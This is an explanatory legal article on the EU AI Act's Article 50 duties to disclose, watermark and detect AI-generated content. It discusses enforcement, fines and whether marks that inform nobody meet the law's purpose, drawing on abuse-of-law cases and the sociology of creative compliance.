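# When machine-readable AI disclosure satisfies the letter but not the purpose of law

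## What the law requires AI providers to disclose and record

AI disclosure rules require firms that make or use AI systems to reveal that a machine produced a text, picture, recording or video, or that a person is dealing with a machine. Some disclosures are meant for people, such as a caption or a spoken notice, while others are machine-readable marks that a generator attaches to its output for another program to read later. In the European Union, the main disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act also requires firms to keep records of how certain riskier systems operate.

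### One picture, from the generator to a phone

Suppose a designer at an advertising agency in Lisbon uses an online image generator to make a picture of a famous footballer drinking a client's lemonade. The footballer never posed for it. Each party's legal obligations depend on its role, and the fullest official account of the roles is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), or the Guidelines for short.

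The provider is the company that sells the generator under its own name. It must ensure that the picture carries a machine-readable mark, which software can recognise and extract without human help, and that other people have a tool for finding the mark. If the designer got the picture by chatting with an assistant, the provider must also make sure the designer knows the assistant is a machine. A provider that built its product on someone else's model may rely on a mark that the model's maker applies, but it must still be able to show that the mark satisfies the law.

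The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The designer isn't a separate deployer, because employees act for their firm. The lemonade company isn't one either, if it only ordered an advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency. The picture is a deepfake because it looks authentic and shows a real person in a scene that never took place, so the agency must label it where people will see the label. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, rules out relying on the provider's hidden mark instead.

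Next the agency posts the advertisement on a social network. The network only distributes the picture, so it has no duties under Article 50 and does not breach it if its software removes the mark while compressing the upload. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

If the agency did its job, the picture carries a visible label when it reaches a stranger's phone, and the stranger knows it is AI-generated. If a fan had instead made the picture at home for fun and posted it, nobody would owe the stranger a visible label, because purely personal, non-professional use doesn't make anyone a deployer. The Commission's own example of such use is a family that puts deepfakes on its Christmas card. The provider must still mark the picture, but that mark is all the Act secures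 for the stranger. It may not be visible, and the platform where the fan posted the picture has no duty under the Act to keep it.

### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 has four main duties, two for providers and two for deployers. Several can apply to the same picture or conversation. Each has an exception for systems that the law authorises or permits for detecting or investigating crime.

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets, but not spam filters or traditional out-of-office replies. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with a human, the European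 Commission wants the agent designed to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Providers can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the system is AI.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The Commission treats marking and detectability as separate elements and writes that fulfilling only one "will not suffice". A provider that marks every image but keeps the only working detector to itself is therefore in breach. The technical solution must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The duty does not cover some outputs,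 including source code and light edits such as spellchecking.

Article 50(3) applies to deployers of two kinds of systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces. Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel or intend, and biometric categorisation systems sort people into groups. Anyone who uses either must tell the people exposed to it. In one of the Commission's examples, the deployer posts a notice at every entrance to an exhibition room saying that a camera will assign visitors to an age group, but doesn't have to explain why.

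Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and to label some AI-generated text. The European Commission treats content as a deepfake if it closely resembles its subject, the subject exists or plausibly could, and the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The disclosure rules are lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, so that disclosure doesn't spoil them. The labelling duty covers text that deployers publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the substance of the text, which takes more than a grammar check, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

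Article 50(5) requires providers and deployers to give people this information in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure, and in line with the accessibility rules that already apply. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from the surroundings. A sentence in the terms of use meets neither standard, and neither does a notice under several layers of menus. Each new viewer has their own first exposure. But for a hidden mark, the Commission treats first exposure as the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens the detection tool.

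Separate record-keeping duties apply to high-risk AI systems, broadly those that serve as safety components of regulated products or work in listed sensitive areas such as biometric identification. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require these systems to write logs automatically while they run, and require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control.

### How a mark works

Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open. The European Commission repeats a list from the Act's preamble that includes watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. Providers may use one technique or several, as long as the result meets the legal standard. Firms that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice go further by committing to both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

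Signed metadata is a statement that the generator writes into the file, such as which system made a picture and when. The generator computes a short digest of the statement and the picture together and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the digest and check whether either has changed. The signature doesn't help if the statement is removed, which happens easily. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the statement. Free-form text is a bare sequence of characters with no file around it, so it has nowhere to hold metadata.

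A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In an image, it can be a pattern of changes to pixel values that are too faint to see but that a matching detector can pick out. Text is harder to watermark because every character is visible. One common design uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary in half for each new token (a word or word fragment) and makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured half. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A marked passage might contain 140, nearly six standard deviations above chance. In a passage of 20 tokens, the same bias gives 14 favoured tokens instead of 10, but unmarked text reaches 14 or more about one time in seventeen. Short marked texts are therefore hard to identify reliably with this design, however well the provider builds it.

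Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The provider computes a compact code from each output, for example from the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image, and stores it. When somebody later submits a picture, the tool computes its code the same way and looks for a close match. Coarse codes survive resizing and compression, but two unrelated pictures can have similar codes, and searching requires access to the stored codes. Fingerprinting is a slightly odd fit for the Commission's list because the file contains nothing for software to extract.

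With output logging, the provider keeps the outputs, or a searchable version of them, and compares a submitted item with this archive. This works for text that cannot carry metadata, at least until someone rewrites it. The archive differs from the event logs of high-risk systems, and it raises a privacy problem because it can contain people's private requests and the answers to them. The European Commission writes that providers should not process information about a content's creator for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data once the purpose of detection is fulfilled. It is unclear how long this lets a provider keep an archive, because someone may want to check a text years after the system wrote it.

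A detector looks for any of these signs. It verifies the signature on metadata, checks whether content's watermark score passes a threshold, or searches a store of fingerprints or past outputs, and it must then report the result in a form that people can read. At any threshold, a watermark detector will miss some marked items and wrongly flag some unmarked ones. Popular "AI checkers" differ from these detectors because they have no mark to check and instead guess from a text's style whether a machine wrote it.

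### Which documents bind

Only the AI Act is legally binding, and it applies directly in every member state. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

The Guidelines interpret the Regulation without adding to it. The European Commission calls them non-binding and notes that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still expects national authorities to use them as their primary reference.

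The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments. One section covers marking and detection by providers, the other covers labelling by deployers, and a firm can sign the section that applies to it. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for AI, will review the Code at least every two years.

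The European Commission calls adherence to the Code a "legally certain way of demonstrating compliance". For signatories, authorities will concentrate on whether the firm has carried out the Code's measures, and they may count those measures in its favour when setting a fine. Firms that don't sign must justify their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one, and can expect more requests for information and access. Yet the European Parliament and Council, in the preamble to the 2026 amendments, say such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Lawyers advising companies agree with the legislators. Reed Smith says adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance, and Faegre Drinker warn that signing is no safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate a signatory. The two positions are just about compatible,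 since a signatory gets an easier inspection but an authority or a court can still find that its marks fall short of Article 50.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A product built to one has a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to request standards that would carry this presumption for the high-risk requirements. They did not do the same for Article 50, so a provider of an image generator can rely on nothing stronger than the Code or its own arguments.

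### Dates, supervisors and fines

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Reed Smith, the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same on 9 July. The amending Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

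On 20 July the Commission approved the content of the Guidelines but did not yet adopt them. The covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), states that formal adoption would wait for the translations and that the Guidelines would apply only from then. Article 50 applied from 2 August regardless. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes the text as adopted and offers it in 23 languages. The Commission last updated that page on 5 November, which points to formal adoption by early November. For about three months, then, firms had binding duties, while the official guidance on them was final in substance but not yet applicable.

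Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). The extra four months applied only to marking and detection, so from August an older chatbot had to tell people it was a machine, even if its text carried no mark until December. Providers do not have to mark outputs from before 2 August. The requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. Under the amended text, high-risk systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

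National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products against EU law, are the default supervisors. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council made a large exception, giving the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border control and finance. The European Commission describes the AI Office's role as "limited". That may be true by number of systems, but the role covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which all come from firms that build their own models. The office can supervise deployers only when they belong to the same undertaking as the provider. In the lemonade case, it could therefore supervise the maker of the image generator while a Portuguese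 authority supervised the agency's label. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

A firm that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this limit to slightly larger companies, called "small mid-caps". EU institutions can be fined at most €750,000. In the cases it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises, order a firm to give access to its system and explain it, and order it to retain data. A firm that does not comply risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority suspects a violation by a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months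 to announce whether it will. Anyone with grounds to believe that a firm has violated Article 50 may also lodge a complaint.

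## The letter and the purpose of a disclosure duty

The letter of a disclosure duty is what its wording requires a firm to do, and its purpose is the result the legislature wanted. A firm can satisfy the wording without producing the result. Suppose the maker of the image generator writes signed metadata into the fan's picture of the footballer and offers a free, working tool for reading it, but the social network's software deletes the metadata on upload. If 50,000 people then see the picture, none of them can use the tool to learn that a machine made it.

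### What Article 50(2) is for

Two sentences in Article 50(2) set out the letter of the duty. The first requires marking outputs and making them detectable, and the second adds four quality requirements and a feasibility clause.

The purpose comes from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble that explain the law but don't create duties. The European Commission paraphrases Recital 133 as calling for solutions that make it possible to detect that an AI system, not a human, produced an output. It describes the aim more fully as enabling people to distinguish AI content from other content and verify its origin. It counts everyone likely to see or hear the content as a beneficiary, along with those who check content on other people's behalf, such as authorities, independent researchers, journalists and platforms.

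These groups need different tools. A detector open only to accredited researchers would help them study a disinformation campaign, but the stranger with the phone couldn't use it. A phone app that checks one picture at a time would help the stranger but be nearly useless to a researcher with a million pictures.

The European Commission also describes a broader purpose for Article 50 as a whole, which is to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud, and to protect trust in information. If a court decides that Article 50(2) exists so that people *can* tell AI content apart, a good detector achieves its purpose even if few people use it. But an unused detector would fail the broader purpose, because it does not reduce the number of people deceived. The narrower purpose is the safer basis for judging a provider, because the Commission ties it to this particular duty and because no provider controls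 how many people check a picture.

The Commission already uses the duty's purpose to narrow it. It excludes content that people will never perceive, reasoning that marking it would not help anyone recognise AI content. It also exempts some internal industrial systems from marking, although the article contains no exception for them.

### How EU courts read a duty

EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules around it. In 2025 the Court of Justice applied this method to another disclosure duty, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the firm's automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm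 gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Despite the refusal, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, concluded that the firm had done enough.

The European Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR stress usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the context, a general GDPR rule that information must be concise and intelligible, and finally the purpose, which is to let people contest automated decisions about them. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to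 understand and challenge the decision.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty on its own. Even a complete and accurate formula can leave the customer unable to tell which facts about her affected the result. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

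A watermark, like the formula, can be correct and still mean nothing to the person looking at the picture. That alone doesn't make it unlawful, because Article 50(2) requires a mark that software can read, whereas the GDPR requires information that is meaningful to a person. The judgment is more relevant to the detector's result, which the Act requires to be clear to people, so a result of only "z = 5.7" is inadequate for the same reason as the formula.

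Some legal terms apply regardless of purpose. In the Halifax case, a 2006 dispute over value added tax (VAT), the Court held that a "supply" of goods or services is an objective concept, so a transaction could be a supply even if the parties carried it out solely to save tax. "Machine-readable" is probably a term of this kind, because software either can extract the mark or can't. Whether something is "effective", however, depends on what it is meant to achieve.

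### The abuse-of-law test

EU law also has a doctrine for firms that meet every formal condition of a rule but defeat its purpose. The standard test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In 1987 the German company Emsland-Stärke exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, a subsidy for farm products leaving the Community. The buyers were two companies that shared an address in Lucerne and had the same managers. Immediately after clearing Swiss customs, the potato starch went back to Germany, unaltered and by the same means of transport, and the wheat starch went on to Italy. The trip was profitable because the refund was high and the import duties were low. German customs demanded repayment of about 320,000 marks.

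The European Court of Justice accepted that the exports had fulfilled all the formal conditions for the refund. It nevertheless held that the company could lose the money if two things were true:

- Objectively, the purpose of the rules "has not been achieved" despite formal observance of their conditions.
- Subjectively, the company intended to obtain an advantage by creating the conditions for it artificially. Collusion between the exporter and the Swiss buyers would be evidence of this.

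It left the national court to establish the facts.

The Halifax case extended the test to VAT. Halifax, a bank, could reclaim only part of the VAT on its building work because much of its business was exempt, so it routed the work through other companies in its group. According to the European Court of Justice's press release on Halifax (2006), a business has no right to deduct VAT on transactions that constitute an abusive practice. For a practice to be abusive, it must produce a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules, and objective signs must show that obtaining this advantage was the essential aim. The Court added that businesses may arrange their affairs to limit their tax, and that the prohibition does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage.

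The doctrine does not apply easily to AI marks. Emsland-Stärke and Halifax were claiming a benefit, whereas a provider under Article 50(2) is performing a duty. If its marks fall short, it has breached the duty, and nobody needs to prove a scheme. Abuse becomes relevant when a firm claims an exception. Suppose a news site appoints an editor to approve 4,000 AI-written articles a day with one click, so that it can use the exception for text under human review. Even then, an authority could find that no real review took place, without having to prove abuse.

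The remedy is also limited. In both cases the Court treated repayment as the consequence of having no right to the money, and said a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. An authority that wants to fine a provider therefore has to show a breach of Article 50 itself.

### Creative and symbolic compliance

Sociologists of law have studied the same behaviour without asking whether a court would condemn it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a law while undermining the policy behind it. The paper draws partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan on creative accounting. One of its examples is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts and losses in the group accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent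 owned more than half its equity or controlled the composition of its board. So a parent and its bank would each take half the shares and appoint half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent controlled every decision while the debts stayed out of its accounts.

According to McBarnet, precise definitions and thresholds make creative compliance easier, because a firm can see exactly what a rule covers and arrange its affairs to fall just outside it. In 1989, Parliament replaced the test for a subsidiary with a broader one based on actual influence. McBarnet also stresses that creative compliance is only a claim to have complied. The claim often succeeds because nobody contests it, and even if it fails in court, the firm usually escapes the stigma of fraud.

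Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied American civil rights law, found that vague rules also cause problems. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises Edelman's 1992 article, employers had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance. They responded with internal offices, policies and procedures, which Edelman's grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes as symbols of attention to law. This response is known as symbolic compliance. In the book *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that judges defer to such structures, treating their existence as evidence of fair treatment without looking hard at whether they work.

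The two accounts differ over intent. Creative compliance is deliberate, while a firm can comply symbolically in complete good faith, believing that a policy and a responsible officer are what the law wants. Both also differ from more ordinary failures, as five imaginary providers illustrate:

- **Plain breach:** the provider puts no mark on its images.
- **False statement:** it tells the authority that its detector finds 99% of marked images, when its own tests found 60%.
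- **Honest technical failure:** it uses and tests a good watermark, but phone makers introduce a new compression format that destroys it.
- **Creative compliance:** it delivers a long article as a series of caption-length pieces, because the European Commission doesn't expect marks on captions, and lets the client's website join them up.
- **Symbolic compliance:** it appoints a transparency officer, publishes a marking policy and never checks whether the detector finds anything.

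The five can look identical to somebody who has only one unmarked output. An authority needs the provider's test results, design documents and internal messages to tell them apart.

Article 50(2) is exposed to both problems. "Effective" is broad enough to defeat most attempts to exploit the wording, but it leaves firms a lot of discretion to decide what counts as success. The Code of Practice limits that discretion with specific measures, and authorities have promised to focus on whether signatories carry them out. That approach is sensible if the measures work, but if they don't, it is the deference that Edelman describes.

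### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the legislature, not the provider, creates the gap between letter and purpose. Under the exception for investigating crime, for example, the provider of an image generator doesn't have to mark photographs that police lawfully create with it for an undercover persona. The photographs will mislead the people who see them, as the police intend. The feasibility clause can also create a gap, by excusing a provider from a result that no available technique can deliver.

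Official interpretation can also open a gap between the letter and the purpose of a disclosure duty. The Act exempts AI systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and the European Commission includes AI translations of text among its examples. The Act's wording would have supported either answer, since a good translation preserves the meaning but replaces every word. The reader of a translated political speech may well want to know that no human chose the new words.

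The firm also makes its own choices, such as which marking technique to use. Where no public standard for detection exists, it may also use its own detector. For example, the image generator might write metadata into every file a user downloads but leave it out of files created with its "copy image" button, which most users press. No statute or guideline required the provider to leave it out, and an engineer could probably fix the problem in an afternoon.

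Finally, third parties change the content after it leaves the provider, as the social network does when it compresses the fan's picture and deletes the metadata. The network breaks no rule in Article 50, but the provider shares the blame, because the European Commission takes "robust" to cover common alterations as well as deliberate attacks, and compression on upload is one of the most common alterations. A provider that knew this and still relied on metadata alone helped to cause the gap.

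Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Only the legislature can remove an exception, and only the Commission or a court can correct an interpretation. A provider can be in breach only for its own choices, which include failing to prepare for what others predictably do.

### Does a provider whose marks inform nobody break the law?

The argument that it does can be set out in six steps:

1. Article 50(2) requires outputs to be detectable as artificial and the technical solutions to be effective.
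2. EU courts read open terms such as "effective" in the light of a rule's purpose.
3. The purpose here is to enable people to distinguish AI content from other content and verify its origin.
4. A solution that enables nobody to do this is not effective.
5. This provider's marks inform nobody.
6. The provider is therefore in breach.

The first two steps are secure. The third relies partly on non-binding guidance, but the recital also supports it. The fourth is close to the European Commission's definition of an effective solution as one that can detect the provider's marks and enable people to distinguish the provider's AI content from other content.

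The argument goes wrong between the fourth and fifth steps, where "enable" becomes "inform". A mark that anyone could check still enables people to identify the content even if nobody checks it, just as an unused fire extinguisher still enables people to put out a fire. The argument therefore succeeds against a provider whose marks *cannot* inform people, because there is no usable detector or because the marks rarely survive ordinary sharing, but not against a provider with a working detector that nobody uses.

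IP Stars, a guide to intellectual property lawyers, published a reading that would save the stronger version. It objected that the Commission, in its May 2026 draft of the Guidelines, relies on detection tools that people must open themselves and does not explain how a hidden mark meets the first-exposure deadline in Article 50(5). IP Stars instead reads Article 50(5) as guaranteeing that people can perceive the AI origin of content when it matters, with the machine-readable mark supplying further details. A purely hidden mark would then never be enough on its own. But Article 50(4) separately requires visible disclosure for deepfakes and some published text. The legislature would hardly have needed that carefully limited duty if all AI content already had to disclose its origin visibly.

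#### The feasibility objection

A provider's best reply is that the legislature's purpose was itself conditional. It wanted people to be able to recognise AI content *as far as technically feasible*, allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. On this view, a provider whose marks inform nobody because nothing better exists has satisfied both the letter and the purpose.

This is right for some content. The earlier 20-token example showed that a common watermark design can't reliably distinguish a watermark in a text that short from chance. If no other available technique does better, the provider isn't to blame. The European Commission agrees that providers need not use technology that doesn't yet exist or isn't on the market. It also says that the state of the art means accepted good practice, which may lag behind the latest research.

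Yet the clause excuses less than the objection suggests. It appears in the second sentence of Article 50(2), where it limits the requirement for the four qualities. The first sentence, which requires marks and detectability, has no such limit. The Commission doesn't apply this division strictly. It allows some real-time content in video games and virtual reality to go unmarked where marking isn't feasible, but only if the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. With that condition, the Commission seeks to achieve the purpose of marking by other means.

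Feasibility is also an objective test. According to the European Commission, it doesn't depend on an individual provider's resources and capabilities, so a start-up without watermarking expertise isn't excused if it could buy a suitable product. Cost is considered separately and can excuse a provider if the expense would be disproportionate to a marginal gain. The Commission accepts less robust metadata as sufficient only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle, so an image generator on the open web is unlikely to qualify.

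So the argument still holds, but it needs the added premise that a feasible solution, at proportionate cost, would have enabled people to recognise the content. The argument then probably doesn't apply to the provider of the 20-token text, but it probably does apply to the provider of the images, because that provider could have used a watermark as well as fragile metadata.

#### Legal certainty

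The other serious objection is about punishment. In Halifax the Court said that EU rules must be certain and their application foreseeable, and that this requirement is stricter where the rules have financial consequences. Article 50(2) gives no minimum detection rate and no list of alterations that a mark must survive, so a provider could be fined €15 million or more for missing a standard that nobody had specified. The standard also changes, because the European Commission expects providers to keep adapting their solutions as the state of the art develops. The Commission's willingness to narrow the duty in light of its purpose doesn't settle this objection, because a firm needs less warning of a reading that relieves it than of one that leads to a fine.

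McBarnet's creative compliers exploit narrow rules, so writing narrower ones may not help. The law review article *Good Faith and Law Evasion* rejects the common assumption that legality requires narrow prohibitions that unavoidably permit evasion. It also criticizes the simple alternatives. Constantly rewriting narrow rules takes a lot of resources and can leave the law lagging behind evasion, and broad standards catch conduct that they shouldn't.

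For Article 50(2), the objection is much stronger in some cases than in others. A provider that offers no detector can't complain of uncertainty, because the text itself requires outputs to be detectable. Nor can a provider that does nothing when its own tests show that its marks disappear from nearly every image people share and it knows of an affordable fix. A provider whose watermark survives most edits but not all has a much better complaint, because it had to guess how robust the watermark needed to be, with only non-binding guidance and a voluntary code to help it.

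An authority can take this into account without abandoning the purpose. It could find that a solution falls short and require the provider to improve it, but impose a small fine or none. The European Commission lists negligence or intent, the gravity of the breach and the degree of cooperation among the factors that affect a fine. A provider that made a reasonable guess and documented it would have a strong case for leniency, at least until the authority told it what was missing.

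## Which AI outputs must carry a mark

A provider must work out which of its outputs need a mark before judging whether the mark is good enough. Under Article 50(2), the European Commission treats a mark as machine-readable if its structure lets software "easily identify, recognise and extract" it without human intervention. A visible "made with AI" label in the corner of a picture isn't enough by itself, even though a program could probably read it. The Commission accepts visible labels only in addition to a machine-readable mark, to help deployers who must label deepfakes.

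The definition doesn't specify whose software must be able to read the mark. Any program that follows a public standard can read signed metadata, but software usually can't detect a watermark without the provider's secret key, so the provider chooses which software can read it. The Commission evidently accepts keyed watermarks, since it lists watermarks among the permitted techniques.

The duty extends to content that mixes human and AI work, so three AI-generated paragraphs in a journalist's article are covered. A video needs marks in both its pictures and its sound, so a provider must mark a cloned voice even if the frames already carry a watermark. The Commission then narrows the duty with a long list of exclusions, some much better justified than others.

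### Outputs outside the duty

The European Commission's exclusion for content that people never perceive also covers content they aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. Some of the results are easy to accept because they don't harm the public. Two programs that exchange anti-spam signals deceive nobody. A music service that ranks existing songs hasn't generated anything, and neither has a car that records its own position. An animation studio can leave its test frames unmarked, as long as the AI system's final output carries a mark.

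The Commission justifies the exemption for business applications differently, arguing that marking would be disproportionate where the benefit is small. It sets three conditions: the output must be strictly technical, only a limited and predefined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and safeguards such as access controls must keep it inside the company. Maintenance instructions for a turbine could qualify. The technician who follows them might well want to know that no engineer wrote them, so this exemption mainly lowers the provider's burden. The loss of transparency is still small, because the instructions never reach the public.

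The exclusion of short text is harder to justify. The Commission excludes single words, image captions, alt-text and interface labels because it considers them unrelated to the duty's objective. But a false caption, such as "Police fire on crowd, Lisbon", can change what a genuine photograph appears to show. The better justification is technical, since five words leave almost no room for a watermark. An exemption on that ground should narrow as watermarking improves, whereas an exclusion from scope remains until the guidance is rewritten.

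The duty also excludes source code and natural-language comments that "form an integral part" of it. Compilers ignore all comments, but a note explaining what a function does is at least part of the program in the sense that a programmer needs it. If a model writes a 900-word comment about vaccine safety above a three-line script, that comment isn't part of the program even in this sense, and it should carry a mark.

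The Commission's definition of source code also includes content in markup languages. Nearly every online news article uses one of these, HTML, and chatbots commonly format their answers in another, Markdown. The Commission can't have intended to exempt all this text from marking, because it limits the exclusion to content meant for a computer to interpret or execute, and the article between the tags is meant for readers. Still, a provider inclined to creative compliance could read the definition literally and claim that most text is exempt.

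Some of an AI agent's outputs need marks, but many don't. If it books a table at a restaurant, its chain of reasoning and web requests are outside the duty, but its email to the restaurant is covered because the staff may read it. Even if the restaurant uses an agent to handle its inbox, the sender can't count on the exclusion for machine-to-machine communication, because it applies only if no person is exposed to the message, and a sender can't know that about an ordinary email address.

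### Edits, translations and summaries

The Act itself makes two exceptions, one for systems that assist with standard editing and one for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Both lower the burden of marking and also serve its purpose. If a photograph had to carry an AI mark whenever software removed a speck of dust from it, the mark would no longer distinguish AI content from other content.

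A broader marking duty would also put visible AI labels on more footage that is genuine. According to PPC Land, YouTube automatically adds an AI label when it finds either SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, or metadata that follows C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. The uploader can't adjust the label.

Google and Meta have both complained about excessive labelling. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. Reinisch (2026) made nearly the same objection in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. The objection is fair for visible labels, but a hidden mark adds no clutter until a platform turns it into a label. The complaint therefore supports a careful exception for editing more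 than it supports a narrow marking duty.

The boundary of that exception is unclear. Suppose a press officer writes a press release and asks a model to make it crisper. The model changes half the sentences but none of the facts. Under the European Commission's general test, editing goes beyond the exception if it materially changes the text's meaning, style *or* intent, which suggests that the release needs a mark. But the Commission's example of a paraphrase that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning, and the release may not meet that description. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, which is difficult for a provider whose chatbot polishes millions of drafts.

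The simplest solution is to watermark everything the model writes, as Anthropic does. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices using Anthropic's model Claude to clean up, translate or format a human draft could leave an AI watermark on it. Two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) partly addressed this concern, explaining that when Claude only proofreads, nearly all the words remain the author's, so the watermark may be too weak to detect.

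A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and a random number normally decides between them. Anthropic's watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but a detector with the key can check whether they fit the pattern. Each choice adds a little evidence that the text is watermarked, except where only one word is right.

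Whether the law requires a mark therefore depends on how far the meaning or style has changed, while whether the text can carry a detectable one depends on how many words the model was free to choose. The Commission requires a mark on a long summary of a report, and the summary can carry one because the model chooses most of the words. A worked answer to a maths problem also needs a mark, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have too little freedom in its wording for a detector to find one. The Commission exempts translations, but Claude's translations carry a watermark anyway because Claude chooses every word.

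The best defence of the translation exemption is that a mark on a translated speech could make people think a machine wrote it, but this applies only when the original author was human. Suppose a campaign generates a watermarked article in English and uses another firm's tool to translate it into Portuguese. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that translation can make their watermarks undetectable, and the second firm doesn't have to add one. Readers could then get an entirely AI-written article with no detectable mark. If the first watermark was as robust as the technology allows, neither provider has broken Article 50(2). For AI-written originals, the exemption saves translation services some trouble without benefiting readers.

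Some of the European Commission's examples for pictures are also odd. The Commission says that changing a person's skin colour requires a mark, but it lists colouring a black-and-white image as a minor edit. Colouring a portrait from the 1930s means inventing the sitter's skin tone and the colour of the uniform. It also lists deleting a background as a minor edit, but the background might show an empty hall that the politician in the picture claimed was full. A list of permitted techniques is easy to follow, but the same technique can mislead in one picture and not in another.

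### What signatories of the Code must apply

The European Commission's Code of Practice sets out specific techniques for meeting the general duty. Signatories must apply both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. The drafters require both because they judged that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's quality requirements.

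Free-form text needs only the watermark, and closed products such as a car's navigation system also need only one layer. Signatories may also replace the two layers with a different technique if they can prove it performs at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own documented tests as evidence, subject to review by the authorities.

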